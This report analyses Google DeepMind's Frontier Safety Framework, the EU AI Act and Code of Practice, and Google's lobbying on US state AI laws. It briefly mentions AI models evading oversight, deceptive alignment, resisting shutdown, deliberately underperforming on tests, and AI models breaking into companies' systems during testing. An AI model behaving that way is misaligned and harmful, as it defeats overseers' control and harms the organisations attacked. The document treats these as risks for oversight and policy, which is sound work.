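# Google and Google DeepMind on voluntary safety frameworks and government regulation of frontier AI

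## How Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works

Google is the main subsidiary of Alphabet, a holding company in California, and Google DeepMind is the Google division that builds the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, runs the division. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, usually puts the company's case to governments. Google DeepMind's researchers, Google's policy staff and Hassabis, speaking personally, sometimes take different positions, so it matters which of them made a statement.

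Several kinds of rules might bind such a company. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the company can later rewrite, and breaking it mostly damages the company's reputation. A statute binds the company whether or not it agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A self-regulatory organisation falls between the two. An industry pays for it to write and enforce rules for its members, and a government agency supervises it. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers.

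Google's rules for frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time, began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to publish protocols for severe risks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they had set. Google DeepMind had published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May, a few days before the summit opened.

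### Thresholds and tests

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's public version list had no newer version in July 2026, and the company's October 2026 safety report still uses the terms from 3.1.

Most of the text concerns misuse, where people use a model to do harm. It covers three misuse domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation. A further domain combines machine learning research and development (ML R&D) with misalignment. Google DeepMind worries that a model could speed up AI research more than society can manage, or work against the people who are supposed to control it.

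To set a threshold, the company traces the foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. That set is a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) is a lower threshold for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. "Uplift" means help beyond what a person could get without generative AI.

| Level | What puts a model there | Recommended security level |
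|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm at severe scale | 2+ |
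| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None specified |
| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

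The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research institute, for how well a developer protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This protection matters because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. Google added Level 2+ to the scale.

Google DeepMind does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Estimating uplift also means guessing what attackers would have achieved without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging".

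Google runs a full capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", in which testers give the model tools and extra computing time to approximate what outsiders will build with it. Later versions of the same model get the full assessment only if Google believes their abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier reasoning. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level (CCL) so that a model does not cross the CCL unnoticed between assessments. For machine learning R&D, the company can also look at how fast its own research is going, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to push a model harder at that task than Google does.

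### An imagined model at the cyber threshold

Suppose an unreleased Gemini model can guide a beginner through most of a serious attack on a power company's network, and it crosses the cyber alert threshold early in testing. Google staff then assess how close the model is to the CCL, consult outside experts "as needed" and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold, which Google itself set.

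If the staff conclude that this model has reached the CCL, no outside body has to confirm the finding. Google must then protect the weights at Security Level 2+, which could include background checks, a dedicated team for insider threats, and exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers, unless it decides that one of two exceptions applies. It may judge its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give to similar models, or it may decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

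Before any general release, the team also builds safeguards against misuse. It can monitor use, verify users' identities, close accounts, pay people who find ways around the safeguards, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Testers attack these safeguards, and the team writes a residual risk assessment, an estimate of the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. For this estimate, the team may consider how many people will get the model, how often such misuse has happened before and what rival models already offer.

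Because the model has reached a CCL, the team must add a safety case, a documented argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind cites a 2025 paper by its researcher Mary Phuong and colleagues, which argues that a model that fails tests of stealth and situational awareness cannot scheme well enough to do severe harm. That kind of argument doesn't apply to our imagined model, which we assume has the dangerous ability, so its safety case has to rest on the safeguards. That case is harder to make because one new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) can undo it.

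The case then goes to "the appropriate governance function", which decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 does not identify this function. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier passage that named three internal bodies that might approve response plans: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation".

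If the model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share information with the authorities, but it does not commit to waiting for their answer. After release, Google monitors use, and material changes to the safety case go back to the same governance function.

Google can bypass parts of this process in several ways. It can release a model to a small group of trusted testers without the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. Its own employees can use the model without the cyber safeguards, because that condition covers only releases outside the company. At the ML R&D levels, the safeguard condition also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but it never stops further training at any level. Only the security condition can do that, and Google decides for itself whether it has met that condition,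 so little of the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all remains in the framework.

### Four versions in two years

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning R&D. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) said that the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time and that it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025.

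Version 2.0, released in February 2025, recommended a security level for each CCL. It also introduced a requirement that a corporate body approve a safety case before general release, and a first approach to "deceptive alignment", in which a system deliberately undermines human control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 that September. This version added the manipulation CCL, addressed the risk of a misaligned model interfering with attempts to redirect it or shut it down, and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments at the advanced ML R&D levels. The misalignment levels remained illustrative, and Google DeepMind set no criteria for accepting or refusing a risk at those levels.

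Version 3.1 filled part of that gap. A model that reaches the stealth and situational awareness TCL now gets periodic risk assessments, although Google can also pass it by judging it very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. The same update created the TCLs, raised the recommended security for the misuse CCLs to Level 2+ and added a three-sentence section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the TCLs and the higher security level but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

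### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models a global public good and adds that some safeguards greatly benefit society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had already described security as a "collective-action problem". Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 4 for the automation CCL, but says the whole field must adopt it.

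This argument is economically sound. If thieves can take an equally capable model from a company with weaker security, Google's expensive security protects society very little, and it slows Google's research. The argument also supports common standards, which one company cannot create alone. By late 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, still short of the industry-wide adoption that Google has in mind.

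This observation becomes a problem when it is used as a test for release. When Google weighs the residual risk of our cyber model, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, Google's release adds little risk and is easier to approve. In an invented example, two companies have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. With one model on the market, attackers carry out 100 serious intrusions a year that they could not have managed without AI, and with both they carry out 105. Each company can truthfully report that its own release adds only five intrusions, so each passes the test, even though the two models together enable all 105.

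Critics can fairly call this an escape clause, even if Google acts in good faith. The least careful developer lowers the standard for everyone, and nothing in the text raises it again. Google also makes the comparison itself and has no duty to publish it. The clause is easier to defend for security than for release. Level 4 protection would be expensive and achieve little if rivals left their weights exposed, whereas refusals and user checks on a Gemini product protect against misuse of that product whatever rivals do.

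### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published it a week later. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it meager. Google said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Fortune reported Bankston's concern that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model and might now go without their own published results.

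That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

The dispute was about the delay in publishing the safety report. There is no sign that Google DeepMind skipped the tests, and MIT's AI Agent Index records the company's conclusion that the model had not crossed the CCLs for autonomy or instrumental reasoning. The delay did not break the Framework, which contains no promise to publish results. The Seoul text includes a promise of public transparency but no deadline, so a literal breach is hard to prove. The parliamentarians still had a point, because a safety report is of little use to the public if it comes out weeks after people start using the model. Google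 had labelled the release experimental, and version 2.0 required approval of a safety case only before "general availability". Version 3.1 refers to external deployments in general, so it also covers experimental releases, except those to trusted testers.

Documentation has improved since. Google DeepMind published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the month Google released that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' archive entry on Google's document, the model had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL.

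Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn of 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, that Google gave it first to vetted cyber defenders, without the usual guardrails. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, sets out the company's approach to the model's safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs past ninety pages and gives outsiders far more information than they got for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assesses the model against the CCLs in every domain, covers independent external testing for each kind of misuse, and examines whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. The acceleration CCL for ML R&D depends on whether the model significantly accelerates research from end to end. Google DeepMind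 finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although parts of the research are becoming automated.

The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cyber defenders first, Constantin (2026) reported on 29 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Google DeepMind's list of model cards goes from Argon's on 13 October to an entry on 5 November, with none for Carbon in between. Google may still have tested Carbon, but the Framework allows a small release of this kind before a full assessment, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google completed one first.

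In September 2026 Google also confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Framework does not cover this kind of incident well. The cyber CCL concerns people misusing a model, and its safeguards apply to external releases, but this model was still in testing. The rules for high-risk internal deployments are more relevant, but Google DeepMind's examples of such deployments are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D, not testing a model's hacking skills.

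### Outside grades

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its reviewers grade companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Google DeepMind a C overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which each got a C+. It found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Much of the grade depends on what a company publishes, so it measures openness as well as safety.

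The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and recommends that it replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Google's CCLs are also qualitative. Version 3.1 of its framework contains no commitment to outside audits, although Google proposed them for the whole industry two months after publishing it. The EU's Code of Practice and some American state laws now call for a published safety framework.

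## Google and the EU AI Act, from lobbying to signing the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It legally requires any company that offers a model in Europe to follow several practices that Google DeepMind had adopted voluntarily, such as testing models for severe risks. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models like Gemini, which customers can adapt to many uses. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

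### Duties, thresholds and fines

Every maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Some openly released models are exempt from the documentation duties.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens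 comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and twice as much data would take it well over. A company can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office. Its transparency chapter has a standard form for the documentation, and its copyright chapter covers the collection of training data and infringing output. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories write a safety framework, assess each model for CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, and report the results to the AI Office. Those four risks largely match the domains in Google DeepMind's framework.

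Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Kroet reports in *Google will sign up to EU’s AI Code despite concerns* that signatories can expect more legal certainty and other companies more inspections. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains that a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods work equally well.

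The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion would be more than $10 billion. Google still needs no permission to release a Gemini model in Europe, and the AI Office can stop one only by ordering that it be restricted or withdrawn.

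### Who should carry the duties

Google began lobbying before the Commission had drafted a law. In May 2020 it urged the EU to rely on existing laws and warned against a single set of rules for very different uses, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. Google's own account, *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper*, puts more weight on its support for a "proportionate, risk-based approach" and for proper standards in sensitive fields such as medicine.

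The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and left general-purpose models out. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of EU governments, proposed duties for the makers of these models. Google objected in feedback to the Commission that July, which Schyns (2023) obtained through freedom of information requests for *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their makers would find some of the rules "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google's vice president Marian Croak had made a similar case in April, at a Politico event that Google sponsored and that featured one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

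Suppose a small company builds a tool on Gemini that ranks job applicants. Google doesn't know about the tool and cannot test it for unfair rankings, so it can reasonably argue that the small company should do that testing. But the small company cannot inspect Gemini's training data or retrain the model if the bias comes from Gemini. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from the organisation ALLAI that exempting model makers would put the whole burden on users, and that small firms might find it impossible to carry. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2022) proposed sharing responsibility along the supply chain, which is the better approach in a case like this one because it makes each company responsible for the part it controls.

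### What Google asked for in 2023

ChatGPT's success made general-purpose models the hardest issue in the final negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. Google had ten, more than any other organisation. The position papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained are better evidence than these counts of how Google used its access.

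In early September Google told EU governments that the Act should cover only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". It also called a duty to disclose copyrighted training material "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

In October, Google published a longer paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which argued that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Two models can use the same compute even if only one has had careful safety testing, and better training methods let smaller models match larger ones. Google preferred to judge models by their performance, and compared this to crash-testing a car instead of checking how the factory built it.

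Compute is a workable first filter because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and Google admitted that agreed performance tests barely existed. Google was right that a compute threshold can miss a small but dangerous model, so regulators must be able to add models that it misses. The crash-test comparison also counts against Google's position on testing. Independent organisations crash-test cars and publish the results, whereas Google called a general requirement for outside testing "disproportionate" and wanted companies to disclose their testing methods but not the results.

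Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Google took a milder position in the October paper, where it rejected a different tier, for "general purpose systems at scale", and said that any extra tier should depend on what models can do.

| What Google asked for in 2023 | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties only where a model goes into a high-risk use | Duties for makers of general-purpose models whatever the use |
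| Capability tests instead of a compute threshold | A compute threshold that companies can contest, plus a power to designate other models |
| No general requirement for outside testing | Compulsory testing, with no requirement that outsiders do it |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | A public summary of training data |
| A code of practice, written with industry, for the most advanced models | A voluntary Code of Practice |

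Google lost its main argument, about who should carry the duties, but won on outside testing and on the code. Google's lobbying was not the only pressure on the negotiators. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models late in the talks, and France and Germany hoped to build their own AI industries.

### The fight over the drafts

Lobbying shifted to the Code because the Act left so much to it. Haeck (2025) reported in February that Walker had called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" in an interview with Politico. He objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and hinted that Google might not sign.

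Google also complained privately to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, confirms the numbers but disputes the conclusion. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops, and in the larger meetings they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

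The investigation's best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The drafters did so in the third draft, and discrimination is not among the four risks that the final Code names for every signatory. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated, but they may have copied a shared trade association text. The timing also does not prove that their request caused the change.

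Google had allies outside the process. Project DisCo, a blog run by a trade association that Google belongs to, argued that the third draft still went beyond the Act. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

### Walker's three reservations

On 30 July 2025, twenty days after the Commission published the final Code, Walker announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google would join. He wrote that the text "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the early drafts did. He also warned that departures from existing EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that reveal trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. He cited no passages, but the Code and Google's earlier objections suggest which ones he meant.

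Under EU copyright law, companies may copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. The Code commits signatories to respect machine-readable opt-outs, keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites and build safeguards against infringing output. Google's clearest objection to the early drafts was to a duty to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, which it said would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final Code dropped it, so Google had already secured one of the main changes it wanted by the time Walker complained about copyright.

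Rights holders think the Code departs from copyright law in the other direction. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that AI companies had used writers' works without asking "and now we have to prove they used it". Her colleague Nina George wanted a list of every copyrighted title used in training, because authors cannot otherwise check whether a company respected their opt-outs, but the final Code does not provide such a list.

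Walker's worry about slower approvals is harder to match to the text, because the AI Office doesn't approve models before release. He probably meant the work a signatory must finish before then. It must complete its risk assessment, judge the remaining risk acceptable and send the AI Office a report by the release date, though it can get a short extension on the report if it sends an interim version. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified.

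Europuls' *A Rushed Code of Practice Risks Undermining Europe’s AI Ambitions* objected that the Code brought back compulsory outside assessment, which negotiators had dropped from the Act. The legal objection is fair, and the exceptions only partly address it. But the safety case for keeping outside evaluators is strong, because a company under pressure to release a model has a reason to interpret its own test results favorably. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". For a company that already tests its models as Google does, the extra work is mostly reporting and finding evaluators.

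Walker's concern about trade secrets is probably about the documentation form and the safety reports, which can describe a model's design, training and the weaknesses that testers found. In 2023, Google called the results of adversarial testing "core elements of proprietary data". Under the final Code, companies send the full reports to the AI Office, which has a legal duty of confidentiality, and can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. This protects Google fairly well from its competitors but does much less to help the outside researchers and civil society groups who wanted to check the companies' work themselves.

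Walker also wrote that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034, but he did not give the method or assumptions behind the figure. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) attributes the gain to the deployment of AI, so the figure is not an estimate of what the Code would cost. Walker did not estimate how much of that deployment the Code would delay, which Google would have to show to use the figure against the Code.

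Meta refused to sign. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, cited unresolved legal issues and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted all three chapters.

### The digital omnibus

After signing the Code of Practice, Google kept pressing for simpler rules. On 1 October 2025, Walker called on the EU to do away with "regulatory complexity" (Varona, 2025, *Alphabet CLO Urges Europe To Clear Hurdles For AI*). He proposed a three-part strategy that began with "smart policy". The case for it included a Danish government estimate that new regulations could cost European businesses and public bodies €124 billion a year (The Digital Insider, 2025, *Google*). That estimate covers far more than the AI Act.

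The following month the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the AI Act and to EU privacy and data laws. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared eight of its main changes with the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups, and found that seven matched closely. The comparison cannot show how many of the seven Google itself requested, because it covers the whole industry and several laws. Google's declared EU lobbying budget rose by €1 million between 2025 and 2026, according to LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026).

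The adopted changes to the AI Act mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027 and those built into regulated products until August 2028. The revision also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent. Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for Gemini, began on schedule in August 2026.

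The Act's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in the same month. Google had signed a second voluntary code, which covers this labelling, in July. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) linked the decision to SynthID, Google's digital watermark. Google had less reason to resist this code because it had already built a tool for labelling AI-generated content.

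### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot check what Google has filed. The closest public document is the long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Its title resembles the Code's term, "Safety and Security Model Report", but Google may have told the AI Office more than the public report contains.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor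 use after release. More than thirty companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Google did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it.

In October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other companies' systems, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reported in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, so it is less clear whether they apply to a model still in testing. The same doubt applies to Gemini's break-ins during tests,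 and no Commission inquiry into those has become public.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office may have plenty of time, however, because the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Under draft rules described by Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

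## Google on US state AI laws and federal preemption

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU AI Act, so the first binding American safety rules for frontier models came from the states, with California and New York acting in late 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Google had already asked the federal government in March 2025 to preempt state regulation of frontier models.

### How preemption works

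The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state rules on subjects it has the power to regulate. Congress can do this explicitly by stating in a statute which state laws no longer apply. Courts can also infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave the states no room. As an example of inferred preemption, Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes a Senate bill under which federal agencies could come to occupy the whole field of AI regulation through voluntary best practices.

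The effect of preemption on Google depends on what Congress puts in place of state law. Illinois, for instance, requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. If Congress replaced that law with a federal audit requirement, Google would still face an audit, but under a single national set of rules. If Congress suspended the Illinois law without replacing it, Google would have no legal duty to undergo an audit, and its own Frontier Safety Framework doesn't commit it to one. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Opponents of preemption call that a "floor" and a federal rule that states may not exceed a "ceiling".

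### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards and policies against critical harms. An early version would also have created a state body to oversee them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Google directly opposed SB 1047, telling lawmakers it would make California one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" anywhere for developing and releasing AI, as quoted in Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta attacked the bill but said they supported reasonable regulation.

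Google's trade groups objected in more detail. A coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained of "untenable liability risks" for developers and argued that late amendments had not fixed most of the problems. Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which also have Google as a member, then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider a veto. Their joint letter, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, objected that some of the bill's mandates went beyond even the EU's AI Act.

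Anthropic, another frontier developer, disagreed and told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and convened a working group on frontier models, whose report shaped the next bill.

### Google's advice on the AI Action Plan

Six months after the veto, the Trump administration was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March, Google urged the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google argued that fragmented rules would slow development and that the subject was "properly a federal prerogative".

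Google asked for a "unified national framework" to replace state laws, but the federal work on frontier risks it described consisted of voluntary evaluations, guidelines, benchmarks and research. It proposed no legally required tests. If Congress had enacted exactly that, states would have lost their power to regulate frontier models and developers would have gained no federal duties, so regulation of those models would in practice have been suspended. By June 2026, Google was instead proposing binding rules, written by an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision.

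On liability, Google argued, much as it had in Europe, that whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that a developer often cannot see how a customer uses its model. But it then went further, saying that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

That sentence doesn't follow from the principle. Suppose Google learns of a jailbreak that makes Gemini write working malware, leaves it open for a month, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The criminal is to blame for the attack, but only Google could have fixed the jailbreak. Under its Framework, Google can also monitor how people use a model it hosts, check their identities and close their accounts. By Google's own test of control, some responsibility should fall on the developer, and a blanket exemption would remove it.

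On disclosure, Google wanted the government to oppose mandates that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to bypass a model's protections. It preferred model cards and technical reports, which it called "already an industry norm". The worry about adversaries is a good reason to keep some test results confidential. The appeal to industry norms is less convincing, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card later that month, and a norm that a company can skip when it is in a hurry is a weak substitute for a legal duty.

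### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Google's claim of support

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The law requires large frontier developers to adopt protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical incidents, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains.

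For Google, the biggest change is that companies must follow the policies they publish, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out before SB 53 passed. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, presented SB 53 as turning voluntary commitments by Google and others into law. The penalties are small. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and Alphabet took in $1 million about every ninety seconds in 2024. Neither law requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

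Google wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) that "we have supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting, but it named no bill. No letter or testimony from Google in favour of SB 53 or the RAISE Act has surfaced, and the groups that represent it mostly worked against them. On SB 53, the committee recorded Chamber of Progress as opposed, and CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended. Anthropic supported it. In New York, NetChoice urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*.

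A trade group's letter doesn't prove what any one member wanted. Google may also have backed a bill privately, or it may have been thinking of Illinois, where the House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, just before the paper came out. Opposing SB 1047 over liability and later accepting a milder law would be consistent. Still, the claim rests on Google's word until it names the bills and publishes its letters.

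Google's silence may not mean neutrality. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) found that Google had organised opposition to AB 566, a California privacy bill, without taking a public position on it. By September 2025, Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 of lobbying in California on AB 566 and other bills, and it paid groups including the California Chamber of Commerce. The total doesn't show what Google spent on SB 53, if anything, and the episode is evidence of how Google lobbies, not of its view of frontier safety laws.

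### The fight in Washington

Since 2025 the federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. These attempts differ mainly in what would replace those laws.

| Attempt | Effect on state laws | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | No enforcement for ten years, in the House version | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against state laws and a threat to withhold broadband money | Nothing yet, though the order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
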